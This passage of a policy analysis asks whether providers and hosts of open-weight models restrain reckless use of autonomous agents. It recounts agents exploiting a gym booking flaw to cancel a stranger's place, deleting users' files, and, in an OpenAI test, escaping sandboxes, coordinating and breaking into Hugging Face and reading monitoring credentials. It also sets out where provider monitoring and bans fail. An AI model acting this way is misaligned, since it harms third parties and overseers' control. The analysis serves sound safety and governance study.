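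The figures don't separate careful users from careless ones, because they don't record how much freedom users gave their agents. Some of the change since May could also be due to people moving to direct accounts, or to providers limiting the use of outside agent software. The shift towards cheap models isn't specific to agents either. Asplund (2026) reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of all OpenRouter use in March to more than half by the summer.

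### Why people choose one model over another

People who leave agents running have the strongest financial reason to choose a cheaper model. In OpenRouter's May list, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output, while DeepSeek V3.2 cost about 25 cents and 38 cents. An agent that read 10 million tokens and wrote half a million every day would cost about $1,875 a month with Opus and $81 with DeepSeek. This supports the lag argument, because most people would find a closed model too expensive for an agent that works around the clock without supervision.

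Free versions of three models handled 17 per cent of the tokens in the May ranking. OpenClaw has a command that searches OpenRouter's free models and can make the top result the agent's default. It ranks them by image support, speed with tools, context length and size, but not by resistance to prompt injection. Step 5 Preview, the most used model in OpenClaw's late-2026 ranking, was also free through NVIDIA in October (*Stepfun ai*, 2026).

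Price matters less to users who have a subscription. OpenClaw users can connect it to a Claude subscription, and each extra task is then free until they reach the usage limit. A closed model may therefore be the cheap option for them.

Reliability, however, is a reason to choose closed models. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that they tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores, and that this matters most when one person keeps bringing new kinds of problems, as the owner of a personal assistant does. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), he counts himself among the many people who still pay for the most intelligent model, though he expects large savings wherever an open model can already do the job. An owner can therefore save money by using an open-weight model to sort receipts every night, but has good reason to pay for a frontier model if the agent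 will run a whole business while they are on holiday.

An owner can also use more than one model. According to OpenClaw's FAQ, people can use a cheap model from the Chinese developer MiniMax by default and switch to OpenAI for complex tasks, in the middle of a conversation or by running a second agent. Such an agent might send 95 per cent of its tokens to an open-weight model and use a frontier model for the few steps that need one. The worst damage it can do depends on the strongest model it can call, even though that model may process very few of its tokens.

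People who want privacy have a reason to run models at home, where their emails and files never reach an AI company. They have much less reason to use an open-weight model through an inference host, which also sees their requests. Those who care most about privacy therefore tend to use small models that lag far behind the frontier. Some of them are also careful people, who may be the least likely to give an agent their bank password.

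Refusals matter more to people who want something harmful or forbidden, and these people can download an open-weight model and undo much of its refusal training. An incautious user who asks an agent to book a gym class or tidy a hard drive will rarely be refused, so they have little reason to look for such a model.

Heavy users who fear losing an account have a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve. OpenClaw can switch to it automatically. The owner lists fallback models in order, and the software moves to the next one when a usage limit or an unpaid bill stops the main model. The agent keeps its tools and permissions. If the main model is closed and the fallback is open-weight, a provider's limit moves the agent to a weaker model, as the lag argument predicts, and the owner may not notice.

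### Accidents and the models behind them

In August 2026, an Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent to book him into a popular gym class. Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (2026) identifies him as Andrew, an employee of an AI company. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Andrew then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent found that any customer could cancel another's reservation, tested this on the person at the top of the list, and moved Andrew from fourth place to third.

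The agent could not put the other customer back. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, cited the incident as an example of an agent achieving what its user asked for in a way the user had not approved. Willison (2026) recorded that the model was Claude Opus 4.6.

An OpenClaw agent also published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice after he closed a code change it had submitted. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Willison (2026) describes the episode in *4 posts tagged “openclaw”*, but it is unclear which model the agent used.

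Most of the other reports involve deleted files. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, an Anthropic safety measure had switched the developer to a lesser model, Claude Opus 4.8, shortly before the accident, which may have contributed to it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* and *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describe similar losses, as does TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

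| What the agent did | Model | Who suffered | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got around a gym's booking limit and cancelled a stranger's place | Claude Opus 4.6 | The gym and another customer | Willison |
| Published an attack on a software maintainer | Unknown | The maintainer | Willison |
| Wiped a 700 GB home directory | Claude Opus 4.8 | The developer using it | Tom's Hardware |
| Deleted a profile directory during a backup | Claude Opus 5 | The developer using it | Tom's Hardware |
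| Deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes | Claude, version unknown | The professor using it | Tom's Hardware |
| Allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds | Unknown, running in Anthropic's Claude Code | The developer using it | TechRadar |

At least four of the six agents were running closed models, and none is known to have been running an open-weight one. The premise that bold delegation happens on weaker, downloadable models does not hold for those four users. Nothing had forced them to stop using closed models.

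Six news stories, three of them from the same outlet, are too few to show which models incautious users generally run. Claude is also famous, which makes its mistakes more newsworthy than those of an obscure model running on a spare computer. The stories don't show that Claude is more accident-prone either, because nobody has counted how many agents of each kind ran without an accident.

The gym incident also did not require a frontier model. Opus 4.6 was six months old by then, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 had already matched it on the UK AI Security Institute's narrow hacking tasks. The booking system did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, so an open-weight agent could probably have done the same thing, which means the lag no longer protected against damage of this kind.

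None of the incidents came near the danger threshold, and in four of them the only known victim was the person using the agent. The six incidents are better evidence of which models careless people choose than of how much harm those models could do.

### The careless, the banned and the independent

Reckless users choose models for different reasons, though the lag argument treats them as one group. Careless users have done nothing to lose access to closed models and have no objection to them. Andrew, who wanted a gym class and had a capable assistant, is a fair example. Such users may well run an open-weight model because it's cheap, but a price cut, a subscription or one difficult task can bring them back to a closed one.

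Even a small share of reckless users on closed models can matter. In the earlier example of ten million users, an average of ten would be reckless. The traffic table gives closed models shares of 35, 7 and 1.5 per cent. If reckless users chose closed models at those rates, the chance that at least one did would be about 97, 50 and 14 per cent respectively. This assumes that reckless users are split between closed and open models in the same proportions as tokens, which nobody has tested. A low closed share would reduce the risk from closed models considerably, but almost all of a personal agent's use would have to move to open-weight models before that risk was negligible.

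The argument fits banned and restricted users much better, such as people whose accounts a provider has closed or who live in countries where it doesn't sell its service. If they can't get access through a new account or a reseller, open-weight models are the best they can use, so the full lag applies to them.

Other people choose to run open-weight models even though closed ones are available to them. They may want privacy or a model that no company can change or withdraw, or they may dislike relying on a large firm. The lag applies to them for as long as they keep making that choice. It is longest for those who use only their own hardware and shorter for those who rent a large open-weight model from a host.

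The lag argument therefore covers banned users and those who choose to be independent of providers, but not careless users. Nobody has measured how large each group is, and people can move between them. A careless user who loses an account becomes a banned one, so if providers were stricter, the argument would cover more people, but providers could no longer monitor them. While careless users stay with closed models, their safety and everyone else's depend on whether the provider notices an agent doing damage during an ordinary request.

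## Do closed-model providers restrain reckless autonomous use?

The first premise of the lag argument, that providers restrain reckless use of their closed models, is only partly true. Providers catch many deliberate attackers, often after some harm has begun, but few of their controls are designed to detect an honest user who gives an agent too much freedom. The controls that do restrain such users, such as prices, usage limits and restricted access to the strongest models, apply regardless of intent. Providers can be reckless themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems.

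### What a provider can see and do

An agent running on a closed model sends the provider the results of each step and waits for the model's next instruction. In principle, the provider can watch the whole task in real time, but it can't easily tell who owns the server the agent is working on, whether the user wanted files deleted, or whether anyone is still supervising the agent.

| Control | What it detects | When it acts | Effect on a well-meaning but careless user |
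|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Nothing by itself, but it gives the provider grounds to act | Before harm, if users read and follow it | Slight |
| Identity check | False identities and banned people who return | Before | None once the user has passed |
| Classifier on requests | Text that resembles an attack or another forbidden use | Before or during | Only if the agent does something that looks like an attack |
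| Account monitoring | Suspicious patterns across many requests | Usually after harm has begun | Same as for classifiers |
| Ban | Nothing new; it follows detection | After, though it prevents a repeat | Small, because ordinary requests rarely lead to one |
| Spending and rate limits | Heavy use | Before | Shortens the agent's running time but leaves its permissions alone |
| Permission prompts | Actions that the agent software treats as risky | Before | Strong until the user turns them off |
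| Restricted access to the strongest models | Customers without approval | Before | Strong, because most such users can't get the model |

Classifiers are programs that score requests and answers for signs of forbidden use. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google runs them automatically and may log a customer's prompts for investigation if they flag something suspicious. Models also refuse many harmful requests, some much more firmly than others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that the nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish testing it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were easier to get around. Testers at Far.ai, also a nonprofit, discovered hundreds of prompts that defeat these models' refusals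 on many subjects, which are known as universal jailbreaks. A provider can fix such a weakness once it knows about it, but until then a malicious user can pick the least resistant model.

Two of the accidents described earlier show that many of these safeguards miss careless use. The agent that booked a gym class exploited a flaw in somebody else's system, so there was an exploit for a classifier to detect. The agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds used the kind of command that people use every day to clear out old files. No filter could distinguish that deletion from a routine one without information about what the owner wanted, and an alarm after two minutes would have come too late.

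A permission prompt might have prevented the deletions. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask before they run a command, but users can switch the prompts off, and those who want an agent to run unattended have a reason to. With third-party software such as OpenClaw, the agent's owner sets the permissions and the provider supplies only the model.

Identity checks mainly help against people who return after a ban. A copy of Anthropic's help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* describes verification for "a few use cases", with a prompt when a user tries to access certain capabilities. The check establishes who the user is, so a careless person can easily pass it.

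Restricting the strongest models is more effective because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's intentions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A hobbyist who would have given such a model free access to a home server therefore can't use it. These restrictions also narrow the gap between the closed models available to careless customers and the best open-weight model, so part of the protection attributed to the lag actually comes from access rules.

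### What the usage policies say about agents

The three largest American providers all forbid fraud and malware, whether a person or an agent carries out the steps, but their rules on careless delegation differ.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, dated November 12, 2026 by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, has very little specifically on agents. Agents that talk to the public must disclose that they are AI. Beyond that, one clause makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents' actions comply with the rest of the policy, which bans exploiting a flaw in a system without its owner's permission. Under this wording, the man who asked only for a gym class booking would be in breach. The clause determines who is to blame after a violation, but it doesn't require anyone to monitor the agent.

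Anthropic requires human review in eleven listed areas, including medicine, law, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person must check the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it or it takes effect. The financial area covers personal recommendations to buy or sell particular investments, so letting an agent trade its owner's savings unsupervised probably breaks the rule. The list does not include paying the owner's bills.

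The rules for machinery are stricter. If a model controls equipment that could injure people, such as a warehouse robot, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, and the equipment must enforce its own limits on things like speed and force. The rules don't require anyone to be able to stop an agent that runs its owner's servers.

Anthropic's examples of forbidden agent use are mostly deliberate acts. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists surveillance, phishing, click farming, harassment campaigns and installing malware, among others. It also bars "unauthorized, illegal, or fraudulent" financial transactions, but that doesn't cover a payment by an agent whose owner gave it the account details. Anthropic has paired agents with crime since its *Usage policy update* (2025), which dealt with agents and cybersecurity under one heading.

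OpenAI comes closest to having a rule against careless delegation. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers actions, including transactions, that materially affect someone's rights, safety or other important interests, and the sensitive areas include financial activities, critical infrastructure and legal matters. It would seem to forbid letting an agent empty its owner's bank account without review, but not letting it order groceries. OpenAI similarly bars users from leaving its ChatGPT agent to make automated decisions in sensitive fields.

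Such a rule is hard to enforce, because a transfer that the owner checked can produce the same requests as one that nobody saw. Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications, according to the change log in its policies. It then dropped the requirement and switched to monitoring for violations. Registration had at least given the company a chance to learn how an application worked before the public used it.

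Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no provision on agents. It forbids automated decisions that materially harm "individual rights" without human supervision in fields such as employment, finance and housing. This rule protects a rental applicant whom a model rejects more clearly than it protects strangers from an agent that its user no longer controls.

A well-meaning user who gives an unsupervised agent a bank account probably breaks OpenAI's rules, may break Anthropic's if the agent invests the money, and probably complies with Google's. Outside the listed high-risk areas, none of the three policies limits how much access an agent may have or how long it may run unsupervised.

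### Bans and the time they take

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many, in the first half of 2026, according to the January and July editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users appealed 398,000 of the later bans and won 42,000 of those appeals. The success rate rose from about 3 per cent to 11 per cent between the two periods, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously.

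These numbers show that Anthropic can remove accounts on a huge scale, but they are poor evidence about reckless use of agents. They cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and one person can open many accounts. Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever banned anyone for supervising an agent too little.

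Anthropic has closely examined far fewer cases, all involving malice. It studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to analyse the attackers' methods. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes spies, extortionists, propagandists and fraudsters.

The best-known case dates from mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and traced it to an espionage campaign, which it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number of them. The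 model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

In the ten days after detecting the operation, Anthropic worked out its extent, banned accounts as it found them, and warned the affected organisations. It made the case public on November 13. The monitoring exposed a skilled and well-resourced attacker and probably spared some of the remaining targets, but it did not prevent the first break-ins. The announcement gives no start date for the campaign, so readers cannot tell from it how long the attackers went unnoticed.

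Later cases give a better idea of how long misuse can last. In one, criminals stole an access key from an AI provider's customer and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, in spring 2026, a lone, politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Stolen keys get around identity checks and make monitoring harder because the traffic appears to come from the legitimate customer.

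The attacks were much faster. Anthropic describes one company that lost data in bulk within hours of the first intrusion, and another where attackers used a single stolen credential to take full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. A ban that takes days can limit how many victims an attacker reaches, but it comes too late to protect the first one.

Monitoring did better against propaganda, where harm takes longer to develop. Anthropic removed a network run by a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which had attracted few real readers. Some detection depends on outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an investigative group, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources among the company's ways of finding abuse. Outsiders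 are less likely to report a careless user's agent, at least until it has damaged someone else's property.

The evidence on the strongest models is more encouraging. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in the period, which involved distillation. All the other cases involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds, and Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so Anthropic had less than three months to catch attackers using it.

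On this evidence, providers push some malicious users towards open-weight models, as the lag argument requires. But this can happen weeks after the misuse begins, and the attacker has a closed model until then. No published evidence shows that providers push careless users towards open-weight models.

### Limits on outside agent software

A pricing change has done more than any other measure to discourage people from leaving closed models running day and night. On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped Claude subscriptions from powering OpenClaw. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that users could still run the same models with the same agent, but had to pay for what they used instead of a flat fee that started at $20 a month. The Next Web (2026) put the increase at up to 50 times some users' previous costs. Anthropic said it would extend the rule to all outside agent software.

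Anthropic's stated reasons were capacity and cost. Boris Cherny, who announced the change, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. An agent that runs around the clock uses far more computing power than a person typing questions, and heavy use can leave less for other users. Anthropic had already introduced five-hour session caps at busy times for the same reason.

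In May, Anthropic partly reversed the decision. Subscribers got a monthly credit for outside software such as OpenClaw, separate from their normal allowance. OpenAI was courting the same customers and offered new business users two free months of its coding agent, Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, had joined OpenAI in February.

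These limits help the lag argument but are unreliable. They apply before any harm occurs, to both careless and malicious users, and they move people towards weaker models. After the April change, Axios found some users looking into models they could run on their own computers. However, because the limits exist to save computing power, they will last only as long as the shortage does. More data centres, cheaper models or competition for customers could each end them without making unsupervised agents any safer.

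A spending limit is also a crude safety measure. It prevents month-long runs but leaves the agent with every permission its owner granted, and an agent can wipe a hard drive after spending only a few cents. The limit works better against slow, expensive harm, such as an agent probing other people's systems for days, than against a single bad decision.

### When the provider is the bold user

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them in isolated sandboxes with fewer safeguards than its customers get. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident that followed to an internal research model that the company had not intended to release.

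The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have had no known solution. Agents that got stuck found ways onto the internet, left messages for one another, pooled what they learned and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to copy the solutions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents involved between July 7 and July 13.

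The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into part of OpenAI's own network and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. Nobody had told them to do any of this. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but continued.

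OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, a team at the company noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service; the security team repaired it and the tests resumed. Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents began only on July 19, after another alert. Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI, The Decoder reports.

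OpenAI wasn't quite an incautious user, because it had tried to keep the agents off the internet. But it took other risks by running large numbers of its most capable agents with reduced safeguards, giving them tasks that none of its models had solved, and continuing after the first signs of trouble. Its training may have made matters worse, because it had rewarded some models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

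The lag gives no protection against this kind of recklessness. The argument depends on laboratories being among the more careful users, but a laboratory has to remove some of a model's safeguards to measure the full extent of its dangerous abilities. During the test, one of the most capable models in the world runs with fewer restraints than any paying customer could obtain. OpenAI may not be unusual, since Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

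The incident somewhat supports the early-warning version of the argument, because the loss of control first appeared inside a laboratory. OpenAI published a detailed account and called the event a "warning shot". But it disclosed its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public, so the case doesn't show whether a laboratory would report an incident that no outsider had noticed.

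A laboratory also has ways to recover from an incident that a person with a downloaded model lacks. OpenAI could halt its test runs, restrict access to the research model's weights and delay further training. The company is also easy to hold to account, and Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena by late August. If a similar agent were running on an open-weight model, the company renting out the computers might be the only one able to cut it off.

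## Can the companies that host open-weight models control their use?

Hosts could control much of the use of the largest open-weight models, because few people own computers big enough to run them. Anyone else who wants to use the best open-weight model has to rent access to it or the chips to run it. But two large services, OpenRouter and Together AI, have rules aimed mainly at crime and let customers choose not to have their prompts stored. A customer they ban can also buy access to the same models elsewhere. Smaller models can run on a home computer with no company involved, though they appear to be a year or more behind the frontier.

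### How much memory the models need

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory close to the processor. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, most of which take 4 bits each, so the weights should need about 1.4 terabytes. NVIDIA's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten of these chips.

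The real file is larger. Hyperstack, a chip rental company, downloaded the model and measured 1,561 gigabytes, which takes 12 H200s. SGLang, which makes software for running models, explains that some parts of Kimi K3 stay at higher precision. The model also needs about 27 kilobytes of working memory per token of text on every chip, so an agent with a million tokens of history would use another 27 gigabytes on each one. The H200 set-up in vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from a similar project, uses two machines, which normally hold eight chips each.

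Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, because it runs 16 of its 896 specialised parts, or "experts", each time. This saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need different experts.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | H200 chips for the weights alone | Smallest practical home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB (1,561 GB in practice) | 10 (12 in practice) | One or more data-centre servers |
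| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 3 | Part of a data-centre server |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2 | Two well-equipped personal computers |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 | A good laptop or gaming computer |

The parameter counts for the two GLM models come from Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* and *GLM-5.3-Flash*. Meta built the last model in the table to run agents on personal computers, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Verdict reports that Meta tested a 17-gigabyte version on MacBooks and on an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card.

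Models can be compressed below four bits per parameter. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the experts at 2.5 bits, which reduces the weights to roughly 875 gigabytes and lets the model run on a single machine with eight H200s. Stronger compression usually makes a model somewhat less capable, and it cannot make Kimi K3 small enough for a home computer. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter on local AI, puts the most memory available in a personal machine in 2026 at 128 gigabytes. To fit, Kimi K3 would have to use about a third of a bit per parameter. GLM-5.3 Flash would have to use about three bits, which would leave almost no working memory. Some hobbyists get around the limit by linking several computers.

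### The hosted lag and the local lag

People who use a host get new open-weight models almost immediately. When the weights came out, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) provided working software and a recommended set-up with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, and AMD (2026) published instructions for its own chips the same day. For these users, the lag is therefore about the same as the published lag of the best open-weight models, which is a few months on general tests and six or seven months on long hacking tasks.

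The lag can be slightly shorter for customers of the developer's own service than for people who download the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on October 23, 2026, for immediate use on the company's service. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, so its customers were 52 days behind the frontier, compared with 64 for people who had to wait for the download.

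The lag is longer for models run on a user's own hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. As of late October 2026, Epoch AI's listed findings included no newer estimate for consumer hardware.

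Epoch's data do allow a rough update. Muse Glimmer came out on August 10, 2026, and scored 83.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The first closed model at that level in Epoch's table is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84.0 in March 2025, more than 16 months earlier. Google's Gemma 4 31B, another small model that was already available, scored 85.7, a level that closed models first passed in July 2025. The best local model in Hugging Face's comparison was therefore about 13 months behind closed models when Muse Glimmer came out.

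One test is weak evidence that the local lag has grown. The gap between Kimi K3 and small models looks much larger on work that resembles an agent's. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model has to complete tasks through a command line, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 per cent, while Muse Glimmer scored 51.7 and Alibaba's similarly small Qwen3.6-27B scored 60.7. On the science test, Kimi K3 was only eight points ahead of Gemma.

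Enthusiasts with more equipment fall between these groups. vcruz305's *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF* includes a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3 Flash that could fit on two linked 128-gigabyte computers. Z.ai rates GLM-5.3 Flash above GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks. If the compressed copy kept that level of skill, an enthusiast running it in December 2026 would be about ten months behind closed models.

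The two lags give different dates in the T + L calculation. Suppose the frontier crosses the danger threshold in January 2027, the hosted lag is 6 months and the local lag is 15 months. Dangerous open-weight models would be available through hosts from July 2027, but would not run on an ordinary gaming computer until April 2028. For those nine months, nearly everyone using a dangerous open-weight model would depend on a company that could, in principle, cut them off. After that, many users would no longer depend on a host because they could run the models on their own computers.

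### What hosts forbid, record and enforce

OpenRouter is strictly a router, a company that passes customers' requests on to other companies' models. Together AI runs open-weight models on its own service. The table summarises OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on August 31, and Together AI's terms, updated on May 19, 2026.

| | OpenRouter | Together AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Contact details such as an email address; minimum age 18 | Details such as an email address and billing information; minimum age 13 |
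| Payment | Card or cryptocurrency, $5 to $25,000 at a time | A valid payment method, with a prepaid balance |
| Forbidden use | Breaking the law or the terms attached to a model | Unlawful material, encouraging crime, malware, and other illegal use |
| Storage of prompts | Only if the customer opts in, apart from temporary storage for some features | None if the customer switches on "zero data retention" |
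| Checks | May screen for known child abuse images and malware | May monitor use for compliance |
| Grounds for suspension | Suspected breach, or a request from a model's provider | Breach, a legal requirement, or a credible risk of harm |

These rules give both companies ample grounds to remove criminals but, like most of the closed providers' rules, do much less about careless users. OpenRouter makes customers solely responsible for deciding whether a model suits a high-risk use. NVIDIA (2026) similarly makes users of its hosted Kimi K3 trial responsible for adding guardrails.

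Together AI's terms contain the more useful clause, which lets it suspend a customer to prevent a credible risk of harm to someone else, even if the customer has broken no rule. That would cover an agent that had started probing strangers' servers. The terms also bar customers from sending Together AI financial or medical information, including bank account numbers. Taken literally, this rules out many tasks people want a personal assistant to do. The ban looks like an attempt to avoid holding sensitive data, and Together AI seems unlikely to enforce it against everyone whose agent reads a bank statement.

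Privacy settings make monitoring harder but not impossible. A host that stores nothing can still automatically check each request as it arrives, but it cannot review a week of requests to see that an agent was gradually mapping another company's network through steps that each looked harmless. OpenRouter sorts requests into categories for its public rankings, but it does not link the categories to particular users unless they have agreed to logging.

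Hosts also process so much text that any serious monitoring has to be automatic, with people looking only at what the software flags. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Fireworks handles as many tokens in under five hours as OpenClaw's 20 most-used models processed through OpenRouter in the month to May. Checking even one token in every million by hand would mean reading about 30 million words a day, which is full-time work for 250 people reading 250 words a minute.

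Low spending limits could restrain unsupervised agents, as they do with closed models, but OpenRouter allows a single purchase of $25,000. Before fees, that would keep about 300 of the DeepSeek agents costed earlier running for a month.

The terms of service that allow a host to act against users are poor evidence of whether it does. Unless hosts publish ban counts, as Anthropic does, outsiders cannot tell how often, if ever, they suspend users under a clause about credible harm.

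### Renting the chips

A customer who doesn't want a host to see any prompts can rent bare machines and install the model on them. When Hyperstack put Kimi K3 on 32 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips on July 28, 2026, at $64 an hour, the model was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the software started. It could call tools and handle its full context of a million tokens.

Running that set-up costs about $3,100 for a weekend and $46,000 for a 30-day month. A determined hobbyist could afford the weekend but not the month, whereas a host will sell small amounts of access for a few dollars. Moonshot also recommends at least 64 chips for efficient use, according to Hyperstack's technical account of the model. These costs push most long-running agents towards hosts, which can at least see what the agents are doing. The pressure is much weaker for a smaller model such as GLM-5.3, which needs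 only a few chips.

A company that rents out chips knows who pays, how many chips they use and roughly how much data goes in and out. It normally can't see the prompts, so a reckless agent and a start-up's customer service system may look the same to it. Its strongest power is to switch off the machines, which would stop an agent that had no copy elsewhere. But it would probably need a complaint from a victim or a warning from another company to do this in time.

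### Model-sharing sites

Sites such as Hugging Face can intervene at the download, which is an earlier and weaker point of control. They can remove a model or require people to ask for access, but removing it doesn't affect existing copies. The page for *GLM-5.3* lists 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. The number of people who downloaded it is certainly smaller, since one company's servers may download the same model many times, but a recall would still have to reach a great many computers.

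Very large models are somewhat easier to contain. Kimi K3 is 1,561 gigabytes, which takes about three and a half hours to download at a gigabit per second and almost a day and a half at 100 megabits per second. Storing large models is also expensive, and QuantTrio asks for donations to help cover it. Fewer people will keep a spare copy of Kimi K3 than of Muse Glimmer, which is 17 gigabytes. But Moonshot AI also links to a copy on ModelScope, a Chinese sharing site, so Kimi K3 would still be available if only Hugging Face removed it.

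The sites help people set up agents rather than restricting them. Hugging Face marked Muse Glimmer's release with instructions for connecting it to OpenClaw and a prompt that the model can follow to install itself on the owner's computer. Another prompt has it deploy itself to rented chips, and that one does include precautions, such as keeping passwords secret and leaving unrelated services alone. The page for vcruz305's copy of GLM-5.3 Flash gives a ready-made command that makes the model OpenClaw's default. The command already includes the option "accept-risk", so someone can paste it in without learning what the risk is.

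### Checking who the customer is

Rules on customer identification would make it harder to rent computing power anonymously. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed a year later.

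The proposal would have done little to prevent reckless use of agents. It covered services that let customers run their own choice of software, which fits chip-rental companies much better than hosts that offer a fixed set of models. The duty to verify applied to foreigners, so it would not have covered American hobbyists. The reports concerned training, whereas an incautious user only runs a model someone else trained.

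A broader rule that also covered hosts would help somewhat after an accident. Investigators may struggle to trace an agent's owner from an email address and a cryptocurrency payment, but a verified name would let them find the owner and stop the agent. People might also be more careful if they knew they could be held liable. However, the host would not learn from the customer's name how much freedom the customer had given the agent.

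### Why one strict host is not enough

A user banned by a closed provider loses access to that provider's models, but a user banned by one host of an open-weight model can get the same model from another. Suppose ten hosts offer a model and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of turning away a particular reckless customer. The chance that at least one accepts the customer is 89 per cent. Strict hosts lose business to lenient ones, and the customer ends up with the hosts that monitor least.

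Routers and model developers could reduce this problem. A router can ban a customer from every model it sells, though the customer can still go directly to a host. Developers can set conditions for all the large hosts at once. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 months.

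Moonshot could use those agreements to require monitoring, but the public licence does not oblige it to, and the licence's only general rule on conduct is to obey the law. The requirement to sign an agreement also exempts smaller hosts, routers that only relay requests, and anyone running the model for internal use, including an incautious user who rents chips.

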